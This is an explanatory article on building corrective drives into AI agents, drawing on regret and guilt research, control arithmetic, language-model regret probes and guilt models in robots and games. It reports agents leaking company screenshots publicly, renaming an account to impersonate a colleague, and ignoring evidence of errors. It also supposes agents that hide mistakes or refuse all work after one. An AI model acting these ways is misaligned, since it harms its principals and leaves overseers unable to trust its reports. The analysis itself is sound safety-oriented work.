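# Giving artificial agents a drive to repair their own mistakes

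## What a corrective drive is and how it can go wrong

A corrective drive is an artificial agent's standing tendency to respond to its own mistakes by undoing them, limiting the damage, compensating the people harmed, or reporting what happened. An artificial agent is a robot or piece of software that takes actions by itself, such as a program built on a language model that writes code, sends messages and manages files. An agent's principals are the people it acts for. Engineers can build in a corrective drive as a fixed rule, or it can emerge from training. The subject matters more as agents gain access to real accounts, files and payments, where the effects of a mistake last after the conversation ends.

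Suppose a company uses an agent to pass documents between departments. A manager asks it to send a spreadsheet of salaries to the finance team, and the agent posts the file in a channel that all 400 employees can read. Correcting this mistake takes five steps. First, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps because someone in the warehouse replies. Second, it has to work out whether its own action caused the problem, a step called attribution. Here, the agent's log shows the post. Third, it has to choose a remedy. Fourth, it has to carry out the remedy and check that the file is gone. Fifth, it has to stop. Designers can easily forget this last step, but an agent that doesn't stop can cause new problems, such as repeatedly apologising to the finance team or deleting every other spreadsheet in the company.

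Real agents have failed at the start of this sequence. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security vendor Glow, described more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations that had become public on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Developers had asked coding agents to show reviewers what a change looked like. GitHub's image upload works through a web browser and the agents work from a text command line, so some of them put the screenshots in public repositories instead. When Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory, the agent wrote that the pictures had to sit somewhere other than the private repository, "so I created a new public repo". The reviewers could see the pictures, so the agent had completed its immediate task, but it did not recognise that it had also leaked company material, and no repair began. At one software vendor, more than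 a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

Agents often seem to fail to act on available evidence of their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and mark where each error began and what any agent did about it. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged some problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. However, the sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every run that an agent rescued, and humans have not yet checked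 the labels.

### Genuine errors and their look-alikes

A genuine error is an action by the agent that was wrong by the standard of its task or its principals. Several other things can look the same from outside. If the agent sends the salaries to the right manager by the approved route, and a thief takes the manager's laptop that afternoon, the agent made a sound decision and had bad luck. If readers score its weekly summary 7 out of 10 one week and 6 the next, although the quality of the work has not changed, the difference is random variation. An administrator may open the finance channel to all staff without telling anyone, which is another party's fault. An employee may also make an unfounded complaint, such as accusing the agent of leaking a file it never handled.

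Whether an agent has made a mistake depends on what it did and what it could have known at the time. A mistake can therefore be harmless, as when the agent posts the file to everyone at midnight and removes it before anybody looks. A drive that responds only to bad outcomes would miss that mistake and would respond to the stolen laptop, even though the agent did nothing wrong in that case.

Attribution also comes in degrees. In the case of the opened channel, the agent could have checked the member list before posting, so it may be partly at fault. Even if it isn't, it should tell someone that the file is exposed. But it would then have no mistake of its own to undo, and resetting the administrator's permissions without approval may well make matters worse.

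In 75 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined, the trouble began when an agent made a wrong decision, fabricated a fact or misread an observation. The other 20 began with defective instructions, garbled handoffs, faulty tools or the environment. Even when an agent did cause the failure, in a team the agent left to deal with the consequences may not be the one that erred. The study also found 25 runs in a public collection where a content filter at the company supplying the model had crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human annotators nevertheless blamed an agent in all 25. Some of those agents may have erred earlier in the run, but developers who trained a corrective drive on such labels would be teaching agents to treat crashes as their own mistakes.

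### Four remedies

Once an agent has established that it made an error, it can do four things. It can undo the error, which in the salary case means deleting the post. It can mitigate the effects that remain after deletion by closing the channel for an hour and asking everyone who downloaded the file to delete their copy. It can compensate the people harmed, for example with a year of fraud monitoring for staff whose bank details were in the spreadsheet. Or it can report the error to a responsible person and hand the matter over.

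Most real repairs need more than one of these. Glow advises companies with leaked screenshots to remove them everywhere and ask anyone with a copy to delete it, which combines undoing with mitigation. Undoing alone can even do damage. Dix and Kefalidou's *Regret from cognition to code* cites research in which people delete messages they regret and the deletion itself causes confusion and gaps in information. If the agent silently removes the spreadsheet, 400 people may have seen one another's pay and the manager will not know. The agent's authority also limits which repairs it can make alone. An agent that is allowed to delete its own post usually isn't allowed to spend the company's money on fraud monitoring, so it has to report the mistake before it can compensate anyone.

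Retrying a task is different from remedying a mistake, which means dealing with what the failed attempt left behind. Wang and colleagues retell the case of an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent opened the user administration page, renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", and sent its question to a different colleague. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, and never restored the account's name. If it had asked the right person on a second attempt, it would have finished the task but still left a false name in the company's directory.

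### Regret in learning theory

Much of the work on corrective drives uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action based on what it observes. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting that represents how well things went. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward.

In this setting "regret" has a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with the human emotion. It is the reward an agent has lost against the best available choice. If the best choice earns r* per round on average, and the choice the agent made in round t earns r(t) on average, then the regret after T rounds is

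(r* − r(1)) + (r* − r(2)) + … + (r* − r(T)).

Imagine an agent that ships one parcel a day and can use either of two couriers, one that delivers 90% of parcels intact and one that delivers 60%. If the agent uses the worse courier for ten days, its regret is 10 × (0.9 − 0.6), or three parcels. If it then switches to the better courier for good, its regret stays at three, and by the usual measure it has learned well. But minimising regret only improves the agent's future choices. It gives the agent no reason to refund the customers who received broken goods, unless the designers write repair into the reward, which brings its own difficulties.

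Computer models of regret can have the same limit. Dix and Kefalidou built a simplified account of human regret into a program that learns a small card game, and the addition cut the number of training examples it needed by a factor of 3 to 10. That gain is large, but it applies only to later hands. They also concede that the mechanism makes no allowance for "if only but I couldn't have known", so it is liable to treat bad luck after a sound decision as a mistake to learn from.

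### Overcorrection

An agent overcorrects when its remedy is larger than the error, targets something that wasn't an error, or is itself harmful. For example, it might delete the whole finance channel to remove one file, or withdraw a sound report because a single reader complained. The harm is easiest to calculate when the agent is correcting a number.

Let an agent aim at zero. Each result equals its current setting plus random noise with variance s², and after each result the agent moves its setting by −k times the miss it has just seen. If the setting is m and the noise is e, the next setting is m − k(m + e), or (1 − k)m − ke. In the long run the variance V of the setting no longer changes from round to round, so V = (1 − k)²V + k²s², which gives V = ks²/(2 − k). The result carries the noise of its own round as well, so its variance is V + s², or

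2s²/(2 − k).

When k = 0, the variance is s², which comes entirely from noise. Any positive k increases the variance, because the agent corrects for noise that will not recur, and those corrections add variation of their own.

If the process shifts so that every result lands a distance d too high, an agent with k = 0 never corrects the shift and keeps missing by d on average. With any k between 0 and 2, the average miss is multiplied by 1 − k each round, so it shrinks toward zero.

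| Strength of correction k | Long-run variance of the result | Rounds until less than a tenth of a real shift remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s² | never |
| 0.1 | 1.05s² | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1.33s² | 4 |
| 1 | 2s² | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4s² | 4, swinging from side to side |
| 1.9 | 20s² | 22, swinging from side to side |

As k nears 2, the variance grows without bound. Raising k above 1 makes the correction both noisier and slower to settle. Between 0 and 1, a larger k settles faster but adds more noise. With k = 0.5, for example, correcting works better in the long run than doing nothing when the shift is larger than about 0.58s.

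Quality engineers know the case k = 1 from a demonstration by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, in which people drop a marble through a funnel at a target on a sheet of paper. Under one of his rules, quoted in Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, they move the funnel after each drop by the full distance of the miss, in the opposite direction. For a stable process, it is better to leave the funnel where it is. According to the Deming Institute, Deming used the word "tampering" for adjusting a process without first studying why its results vary. The Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a version with a toy catapult, in which volunteers who adjusted as they saw fit to hit the target produced the most scatter. The scatter fell markedly when the team stopped the catapult from moving and always launched it in the same way, which reduced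 the noise at its source instead of correcting for each result.

The funnel lesson holds for a process that is already on target and stays there. Many processes drift, so the lesson doesn't mean that agents should mostly leave things alone. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that active control seldom raises variance in the continuous process industries, where engineers have used it with excellent results for decades.

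How strongly to correct therefore depends on how much of what the agent sees is error. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy readings, gives the answer as a formula. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use it for learning in people and animals, and in the notation above it reads

k = (w + v)/(w + v + s²),

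where w is the variance of the agent's present uncertainty about the process and v is the variance of the real change from one round to the next. If v is half of s², k settles at 0.5. If v is a ninetieth of s², k settles at 0.1. Where a machine merely starts off target and then holds steady, v is zero and k ought to fade: an agent that knows nothing at the outset should correct the whole of the first miss, half of the next, a third of the one after. *A unifying view of some process adjustment methods* (2003) treats this starting problem with the same filter. The fading amounts to a built-in stopping rule, since the agent corrects less as it becomes surer of its setting.

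An agent seldom knows v and s² in advance, and both produce surprising results. It cannot tell them apart from one surprise, but it can from a series because, as Piray and Daw explain, real change makes successive results resemble each other while noise makes them less alike. People find it hard to tell the two apart. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, give the example of a slow drive to work. If a broken-down lorry caused the delay, the driver should keep to the usual route the next day, but if new road works caused it, the driver should look for another. In their experiment, 70 people chose repeatedly between two shapes with varying wins and losses. Participants gave recent outcomes more weight when the underlying values were changing quickly, as they should, but did not consistently give them less weight when the outcomes were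 merely noisy. Pulcu and Browning's best explanation was that people estimate noise too coarsely and mistake some of it for change.

The salary file differs from a marble in that the agent can look in its log to see whether it posted the file, and doesn't need a run of similar leaks before taking it down. The arithmetic applies to how the agent changes its habits afterwards, such as whether it checks a channel's membership more carefully or refuses to send spreadsheets to anyone.

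Corrective drives differ in what triggers them, how they assign fault, what remedy follows, and what ends them. For the agent that aims at zero with a fixed k, any miss triggers the drive. The agent treats every miss as evidence against its own setting and corrects by k times the miss, and nothing ends the drive.

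## Human regret and guilt, and how far the comparison carries

People also have a drive to repair their mistakes. Someone who forgets to collect a friend from the station feels bad, recognises that nobody else is to blame, pays for the taxi, and stops thinking about it once the friend forgives them. Psychologists divide this response into several emotions. Regret is the unpleasant comparison between what happened and what would have happened after a different choice. Guilt arises when people think they have harmed someone or broken a moral standard, and it usually brings an urge to make amends. Experiments can partly separate these responses, which helps in judging which of them an artificial agent could share.

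### Regret and the rejected option

Much of the evidence on regret comes from a simple gambling game. In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004) showed people two wheels of fortune on a screen. Each wheel had two sectors, sized by probability, with wins or losses of 50 or 200 French francs. Players picked a wheel, watched an arrow spin, and then rated how they felt from −50 (extremely sad) to +50 (extremely happy). In some blocks only the chosen wheel had an arrow, while in others both did, so players also saw what the rejected wheel would have paid.

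This design separates regret from disappointment. A player who loses 50 on a wheel that could have paid 200 may feel disappointed, but had no control over where the arrow stopped. The player may feel regret if the other wheel pays 200, because they could have chosen that wheel. The 18 healthy players reacted to both comparisons, and more strongly when the better result was on the rejected wheel. They felt bad about losing 50 when the rejected wheel won 200, but roughly neutral about the same loss when the rejected wheel lost 200. Even a win of 50 could make them unhappy if the other wheel had won more.

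Five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, were happier when they won than when they lost, but the rejected wheel's result had no effect on their ratings. The experimenter checked that they had registered the outcome of each gamble, so they had not missed it. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes responded much as the healthy players did.

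Camille and colleagues also tested whether players chose so as to avoid regret. Let x1 and y1 be the higher and lower amounts on wheel 1, and x2 and y2 those on wheel 2. Their measure of anticipated regret is

r = |y2 − x1| − |y1 − x2|.

The first term is the gap between the two payouts if a player chose wheel 2, got its lower amount and saw wheel 1 land on its higher one. The second term is the same gap after choosing wheel 1, so a positive r favours wheel 1. Suppose wheel 1 offers 50 or −200 and wheel 2 offers 200 or −50. Then r = 100 − 400 = −300. In the fitted model, each unit of r adds about 0.008 to the logarithm of the odds that a healthy player picks wheel 1, so r alone cuts those odds by a factor of about eleven. For the patients, the weight on r was a quarter as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They chose by expected value, the average payout weighted by probability,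 while the healthy players also took account of r.

On average, the healthy players gained about 367 francs and the patients lost 110. This doesn't establish that regret improves decisions in general, because the experimenters had arranged for the wheel with the higher expected value to win less often, so that the game would produce enough bad outcomes. The patients therefore lost money by following a strategy that would normally be recommended. The experiment is good evidence that regret makes people respond to feedback, but weaker evidence that it makes them choose well.

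In *Regret and its avoidance* (2005), Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 healthy volunteers during 192 rounds of a similar game. To control for responsibility, they let the volunteer choose a wheel in only half the rounds. In the rest, a computer chose at random and the volunteer just pressed the matching button. Volunteers' hearts beat faster when they chose for themselves, and only in those rounds did activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, differ between wins and losses. When volunteers had chosen and could see both results, activity in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex increased with how much better the rejected wheel had done than the chosen one. Disappointment correlated with activity in other areas, including part of the brainstem.

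As the game went on, the volunteers made more choices that avoided regret, sometimes accepting a lower expected value to do so. Just before they chose, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, a region important for emotion, correlated with their accumulated regret. Coricelli and colleagues conclude that the same circuitry handles both experiencing and anticipating regret. Scans of 15 people can't establish that this activity causes the change in behaviour, although the patients' results support that interpretation.

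Coricelli and colleagues looked for regret only in the rounds where volunteers chose, so they did not directly test whether regret fades when the computer chooses. The review *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression* describes another experiment that varied how responsible people were for an outcome. The amygdala responded more strongly to regrettable results when people had more responsibility.

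Part of the comparison doesn't require language. In *The Road Not Taken*, Steiner and Redish (2012) recorded neural activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats running a maze. When a rat reached a feeding site and found no food, the neural pattern for reward faded at that site and then switched to represent the place where the food would have been.

The gamblers in these experiments can feel regret without having made a mistake. A player who picks the wheel with better odds and loses has had bad luck. Seeing that the other wheel gave a better result triggers regret, even if choosing it would have been unreasonable.

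### Guilt, shame and the urge to repair

Regret and guilt overlap so much that some researchers treat them as one emotion. In *The role of interpersonal harm in regret and guilt* (2008), Zeelenberg and Breugelmans mention a survey of everyday language in which regret came second to love among the emotions people named, but the survey counted guilt and remorse as regret. The difference matters for a corrective drive because a guilty person usually has someone to compensate, whereas the gamblers could do nothing about a bad spin except choose differently next time.

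*Interpersonal Effects of Guilt* (Scaffidi Abbate, 2022) distinguishes guilt, which concerns a specific act, from shame, which concerns the whole self. People who describe guilt worry about their effect on others, while people who describe shame worry about how others judge them. Guilt tends to lead people to make amends, whereas shame tends to make them withdraw. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) gives the example of a liar, who may feel guilty for having told a lie or ashamed of being a liar.

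In the salary spreadsheet case, an agent that behaved like a guilty person would delete the post and tell the manager, while one that behaved like an ashamed person might delete the log entry and stop answering messages. Developers who penalise an agent whenever somebody discovers a mistake may teach it to hide its mistakes, because hiding a mistake avoids the penalty just as well as repairing it does.

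Guilt can change how people treat others. Scaffidi Abbate cites an experiment by Ketelaar and Au in which people who felt guilty after acting selfishly towards a partner cooperated more in later rounds. In a study by Hopfensitz and Reuben, people punished by others for selfish play refrained from retaliating only if they also felt guilt or shame. This suggests that blame works best when the person accepts having done wrong.

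Psychologists disagree about what guilty people are trying to achieve. Scaffidi Abbate lists four explanations. Each implies a different point at which attempts at repair would stop, and a different way that an agent built on it could fail. The failures in the table are inferences, not experimental results.

| What the guilty person wants | What would end the motive | How a similar agent could fail in the salary case |
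|---|---|---|
| To repair this particular wrong | The damage is gone | Someone else deletes the file, so the agent never reports its mistake |
| To make up for wrongdoing as such | A good deed of some kind | It does extra work for the finance team and leaves the file up |
| To improve their standing | Other people's approval | It writes an excellent apology, or conceals the leak |
| To stop feeling guilty | Relief from any source | It learns to avoid noticing its mistakes |

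Having someone else repair the damage is one way to distinguish these motives. *The exemplary social emotion guilt* (de Hooge, 2012) reports five experiments that did this. The people who had caused the damage felt less guilty, intended to do less to make amends, and behaved less helpfully. If they had mainly wanted to win back the victim's good opinion, another person's repair should have made little difference. The result suggests that guilt depends largely on whether somebody has dealt with the damage. In a corrective drive, this property would be useful for keeping an agent from issuing a second refund for the same broken parcel. It would be less useful for reporting mistakes, because a manager still needs to know about a leak after someone else has cleaned it up.

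### Harm without fault

People also respond strongly to harm they caused without being at fault. In his essay *Moral Luck*, first published in 1976, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident will wish it had not happened, but the driver will feel something that even a spectator beside him in the cab does not. Williams called this "agent-regret", the regret a person feels about events because they were his own doing. Friends will rightly try to console the driver by telling him he could not have prevented it, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

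Suppose an automated lorry brakes correctly and still hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van. For practical reasons, the lorry should do more than a passing vehicle. It is at the scene and has the best record of what happened, so it should stop, call an ambulance, preserve its recordings and inform its operator. It might also turn out to be at fault, since an investigation could find that it should have slowed down beside the van, and the child needs an ambulance before the investigation finishes.

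However, the lorry should not change how it drives merely because a child was hurt. If it was driving as well as anyone could, lowering its speed everywhere or refusing to use streets with parked vans would be overcorrection. Machines should therefore respond to harm they have caused, even blamelessly, by helping and reporting, and should change their policy only when there is evidence of an error.

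Williams also offered a way to tell agent-regret from a mere acceptance that one ought to pay, which is to ask whether the person would think an insurance payment does just as well. The driver may want to do something for the family himself, even if an insurer has already paid. An automated lorry has no obvious equivalent of that wish, and its designers don't need to imitate it to get an ambulance to the scene.

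### How the human drive misfires

People often judge a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in five studies with undergraduates, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Participants rated the decision more highly when the operation succeeded than when the man died, although they knew everything the physician had known. Participants who were asked whether they should consider the outcome agreed that they should not, but they still let it affect their ratings.

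Even if only survivors can expect to reach 70, the operation gives the man 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 expected years, compared with 10 without it. Suppose an agent advises patients in this position and treats any death as proof of a mistake. After 20 operations, there is an 81% chance that at least one patient has died. If the agent then stops recommending the operation, each later patient loses 3.8 years on average.

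Baron and Hershey found a similar bias involving rejected options. In their money gambles, participants thought better of someone's reasoning when the option that person had rejected turned out badly. The same comparison with the rejected option produces regret in the wheel game, and it can mislead people about the quality of a choice.

People may also punish themselves when they can't repair the harm. In an experiment that Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg published in 2009, participants believed that their own lack of effort had cost a partner money. Those who had no chance to make up for it in a later round were more likely to impose financial penalties on themselves than those who did. Pacific Standard's *I Am Forever in Your Debt* quotes the two researchers as finding no self-punishment among people who could compensate the victim. They called this self-punishment when repair is impossible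 the Dobby effect, after the house-elf in the Harry Potter books.

The magazine Discover describes another experiment, in which participants wrote about either rejecting someone or an ordinary interaction. Those who wrote about rejection then held a hand in icy water for longer than the others. Afterwards, participants who had used icy water reported less than half as much guilt as those who had used warm water, although the people they had rejected gained nothing from it.

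*Moral masochism*, a paper on guilt and self-punishment, notes that these two experiments do not necessarily show that guilt in particular was the motive. The risk for a designer is similar whether or not it was. An agent that cannot recover a deleted database might shut down its own account or refuse all further work, which would harm its principals a second time. When an agent cannot undo a mistake, it needs another useful remedy, such as reporting the loss.

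Even successful compensation can harm other people. Scaffidi Abbate gives the example of someone who spends more time with a loved one they have hurt, while another person is left worse off. *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues, 2011) reports a series of experiments that induced guilt in various ways. Guilty people treated their victim better at the expense of others around them, but not at their own expense. For example, a person with 30 euros to divide might normally give 10 to a friend, give 10 to a colleague and keep 10. After letting the friend down, the same person might give the friend 15 and the colleague 5. The friend might think this generous, although the extra 5 euros came entirely from the colleague's share.

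Guilt and regret can also last too long. According to Scaffidi Abbate, people with greater guilt tend to have worse depression and more obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Dix and Kefalidou compare persistent brooding to the common machine-learning technique of training a program on several copies of a rare but important example. The repetition helps the program learn from a disaster without the disaster having to happen again. Unlike brooding, this repetition has a limit, because developers decide how many copies to use.

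### Which parts carry over to machines

An artificial agent can have a counterfactual signal, which measures how much better another action would have been. Dix and Kefalidou's card-playing program computed one. But they chose a game simple enough that the program could work out afterwards exactly what another move would have brought, and the wheel experiments also displayed the result of the rejected option. Most agents don't get this information. An agent that leaked a file by posting it can infer that the file would otherwise have stayed private, but an agent that lost a customer after offering a small discount can't tell whether a larger one would have helped.

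Dix and Kefalidou point out that people feel more regret when a small change in their own behaviour would have avoided the harm. Someone who nearly bought a lottery ticket with their birth date as the number, and then sees that number win, feels worse than someone who never considered it. Designers could have an agent weight its mistakes the same way, so that it learns most from those that a single extra check would have prevented.

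Attribution to self also carries over to machines, which may have an advantage because they can check a log instead of relying on memory as people do. In Coricelli and colleagues' experiment, people responded differently to wins and losses when they had made the choice themselves. An agent could make the same distinction by checking whether it chose an action or was following an instruction. It would still have to decide whether the choice was wrong, which the human signal in the wheel game does not indicate.

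The most useful part of human guilt to copy may be a motive that ends when the damage is gone. An agent that leaked a file, for example, can check that the file has been deleted and that nobody still has a copy, then return to its other work. Its designers should tie the stopping point to the condition of the people harmed, not to a number inside the agent, since people can evidently reduce their own guilt by putting a hand in a bucket of ice, which doesn't help anyone they harmed.

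The comparison weakens when an agent has no memory between sessions. The volunteers in the scanner avoided regret more as they experienced more of it, but such an agent can't accumulate experience from one session to the next. Developers can give it written notes or retrain it on past mistakes, but notes can preserve a bad habit as easily as a lesson. For example, the coding agents that Glow described saved their leaky workaround as a reusable skill.

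Human guilt also presupposes one body and one life. Suppose a company runs 200 copies of the same agent, and one of them overcharges a customer by 30 euros. The customer receives 6,000 euros if every copy reads the record, recognises the action as its own and sends a refund, but nothing if every copy assumes that another will handle it. The copies need a shared list on which one of them claims the repair and the others can see when it is complete. They would then respond somewhat like the people de Hooge studied, whose guilt fell once someone else had repaired the damage.

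People feel discomfort over their mistakes and often lose money. A deployed agent loses nothing unless its designers build in a penalty, as Cimpeanu and colleagues do by deducting points from simulated players that feel guilty. Without a penalty, a drive to repair is more likely to misfire as guilt did in de Hooge and colleagues' experiments, where guilty people compensated victims at other people's expense. When an agent has no money of its own, every refund it offers comes from its principals or another customer, so its generosity is not evidence of restraint.

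People who express regret usually have some inclination to act on it, though they can also apologise insincerely. Language models learn to write from human text that includes many apologies, so they can produce the words whether or not they have any such inclination. For example, agents have written fluent apologies after destroying users' data.

### Regret neurons in language models

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models*, searched for regret inside three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They defined regret as the model explicitly expressing regret when shown evidence against something false it has written.

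The researchers gave the model fabricated evidence for a wrong answer to each of 1,356 factual questions. After it answered, they gave it a vague hint and asked whether it regretted its previous answer. They then gave it the true evidence and asked, "Which previous answer do you regret?" In these prompts, the researchers told the model what it had answered, introduced the word "regret", and, in the last step, assumed that there was something to regret.

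A language model processes text in small units called tokens, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Cui and colleagues collected hidden states from places where the model had written the word "regret" and from equivalent positions in the first answers, which contained no regret. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell the two groups apart. With hidden states from the final layer, the probe was right 98.2% of the time for the smallest model, 97.3% for the middle one and 99.7% for the largest.

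These accuracies are high, but a probe could achieve them by detecting the word "regret" or that someone had just corrected the model. The comparison includes no cases in which the model wrote "regret" for another reason, such as quoting a character in a novel, or in which its first answer was right and the later evidence was false. Without such cases, the probe can't distinguish a response to error from a response to pressure.

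To find "regret neurons", Cui and colleagues treated each number in the hidden state as a neuron and compared its activity across the two groups. A neuron's score is the average of a/(a + b) over all pairs, where a is its activity in the regret example and b is its activity in the paired example without regret. In the largest model, they counted a neuron as a regret neuron if its score was more than 0.03 standard deviations above the average, which is a very low threshold. Neurons at least as far below the average counted as non-regret neurons, and those in between as dual neurons.

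Cui and colleagues then disabled groups of neurons by setting them to a fixed value, and ran the probe again. Disabling the 557 regret neurons of the largest model left the probe's accuracy at 99.6%. Disabling the regret and dual neurons together reduced it to 49.3%. They conclude that the model represents regret through groups of neurons working together, and that these neurons causally affect how it expresses regret.

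The first conclusion has some support. When Cui and colleagues disabled the same number of neurons at random, the probe's accuracy stayed at 99.7%, so the choice of neurons mattered. But the combined intervention disabled 7,889 of 8,192 neurons, and the remaining 303 were all non-regret neurons. The probe then labelled every example "no regret", which is right about half the time. The second conclusion does not follow, because they scored the interventions by the probe's accuracy and not by what the model went on to write.

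A model can also represent regret without having a drive to correct its mistakes. It may encode the difference between an answer it has just withdrawn and one it has not, and still do nothing about the consequences of the withdrawn answer. In these conversations, the only thing to repair was the answer itself, and the prompt asked for a new one. Much better evidence would come from an agent that has made a real mistake, such as overwriting a colleague's file. Strengthening the supposed regret neurons would have to do more than lengthen the agent's apologies. If it made the agent more likely to restore the file, and had no such effect when the file was intact, the neurons would look like part of a drive.

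The errors in the dataset are also unusual. The model gave wrong answers because the researchers had planted false evidence, so the fault was largely theirs. A careful agent might reasonably withdraw the answer and explain that its source was unreliable. A model that instead expressed regret whenever someone contradicted it would score well as a source of regret examples, even if it judged its own mistakes poorly.

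### Whether only the function matters

One reply to these doubts is that a corrective drive does not require feelings, only that an agent notices its mistakes, attributes them correctly, repairs them and then stops. Dix and Kefalidou's program supports this reply, since it learned faster through calculation alone. Machines might even improve on people. According to Dix and Kefalidou, people can often reason that an event will never happen again, but they regret it just as much. A designer could let the same reasoning switch off a machine's correction.

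The patients in the wheel game are a harder case for the reply. They could speak, cared about winning, and knew what the other wheel had paid, but they did not learn to avoid regret. Knowing about a better alternative was evidently not enough to change their choices. A defender of the reply can answer that the patients lacked a connection between the comparison and the next decision, and that an engineer can build this connection without any feeling. The experiment can't settle this, because the patients had lost both the emotion and the adjustment. But it does give a reason not to infer that an agent has a drive to repair its mistake just because it can describe the mistake accurately, since the agent may lack the same connection.

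The reply also depends on whether the program is meant to have the function of regret or of guilt. Regret serves only to improve later choices. To have the function of guilt, a program must also act on the damage. Having that function seems sufficient for undoing a mistake, limiting its effects or reporting it, since a customer who wants deleted photographs restored does not need the agent to have suffered.

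Apologies are valuable partly because they are difficult to make. According to Discover, Nelissen suggested that self-punishment may signal remorse to the victim when the wrongdoer has no less painful way to show it. An agent can send a thousand apologies with almost no effort, so a victim learns little from them about how it will behave. Victims who want that kind of assurance have to get it from the company that runs the agent, which can lose money and customers if the mistake happens again.

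## Artificial guilt in robots and game-playing agents

Several research groups have represented guilt in an agent as a number that rises after certain events and changes what the agent does next. None of these designs requires the agent to feel anything. They differ mainly in which events raise the number, which determines whether the agent responds to its own mistakes or to something else.

### A military robot that loses its weapons

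*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype that uses guilt to change a robot's behaviour on the battlefield. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) explains how it works. Before each attack, a component called the ethical governor checks the plan against the laws of war and estimates the civilian damage. After the attack, the adaptor raises a guilt variable if operators or other friendly personnel criticise the robot, or if the damage the robot observes exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin.

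After an attack, the adaptor adds

a × (σ₁F + σ₂N + σ₃X + σ₄B)

to the robot's guilt. F is the number of friendly casualties and N the number of noncombatant casualties. X and B are the noncombatant casualties and the damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed. The factor a falls from 1 for a mission of low importance to 0.5 for one of high importance. In the demonstration, the weights σ₁ to σ₄ were infinity, 1, 50 and 25, which Arkin and colleagues chose arbitrarily.

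In the demonstration, a simulated unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm. The bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. The program scores each underestimate as 1, so on a mission of medium importance the guilt is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. The deaths themselves contribute only 1.5 points, and the other 56.25 come from the failed predictions.

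This total exceeds the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. The helicopter then attacks a second target with missiles and again does more harm than it predicted. Its guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon, though the helicopter can still fly reconnaissance. Guilt cannot fall during a mission, although an operator can override the restriction.

A failed prediction is better evidence of a mistake than a bad outcome alone, but it isn't proof. A family might walk into the street after the robot has released a bomb on good information. Even unjustified criticism raises the robot's guilt. The same mistaken bombing would also add 77 points of guilt on an unimportant mission but 38.5 on an important one.

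The adaptor does nothing for the people already hurt. The psychological model that Arkin and colleagues adapted includes an urge to make restitution, but their version leaves it out. Arkin writes in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that the aim is to make such events less likely to recur. Smaller weapons may achieve that, but switching off the bombs does not correct the robot's damage estimates, and in the demonstration it underestimates the harm again at the second target. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but had not built it. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the architecture.

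### Guilt among agents that can exploit it

A commander can install guilt in a robot, but among agents that copy whichever behaviour earns most, guilt has to survive competition from agents without it. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han studied this competition in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Journal of the Royal Society Interface, July 2025). Their 2023 preprint describes the model in detail.

Pairs of simple agents play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, each choosing in every round whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by a larger amount, b. If c = 1 and b = 2, two helpers earn 1 each and two refusers earn nothing, while an agent that refuses a helper earns 2 and leaves the helper with −1. In a single round, an agent always earns more by refusing, whatever its partner does. Over ten rounds, however, two agents that always help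 earn 10 each, while two that always refuse earn nothing.

Some guilty agents refuse to help in the first round, take a guilt penalty γ that lowers their payoff, and help from then on. Those with unconditional guilt do this whether or not their partner shows guilt. Those with social guilt do it only if their partner also shows guilt after refusing, and checking this lowers their payoff by a further γₛ. Other agents in the population always help, always refuse, or take the guilt penalty but keep refusing.

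Suppose γ = 1. An unconditionally guilty agent that meets a constant refuser loses 1 to guilt, then 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds. It finishes on −10 and the refuser on 18. A socially guilty agent sees that the refuser shows no guilt, so it keeps refusing, and its only loss is the deduction for checking. When two socially guilty agents meet, each loses 1 to guilt, then gains 1 a round for nine rounds. Each finishes on 8, less the deduction for checking.

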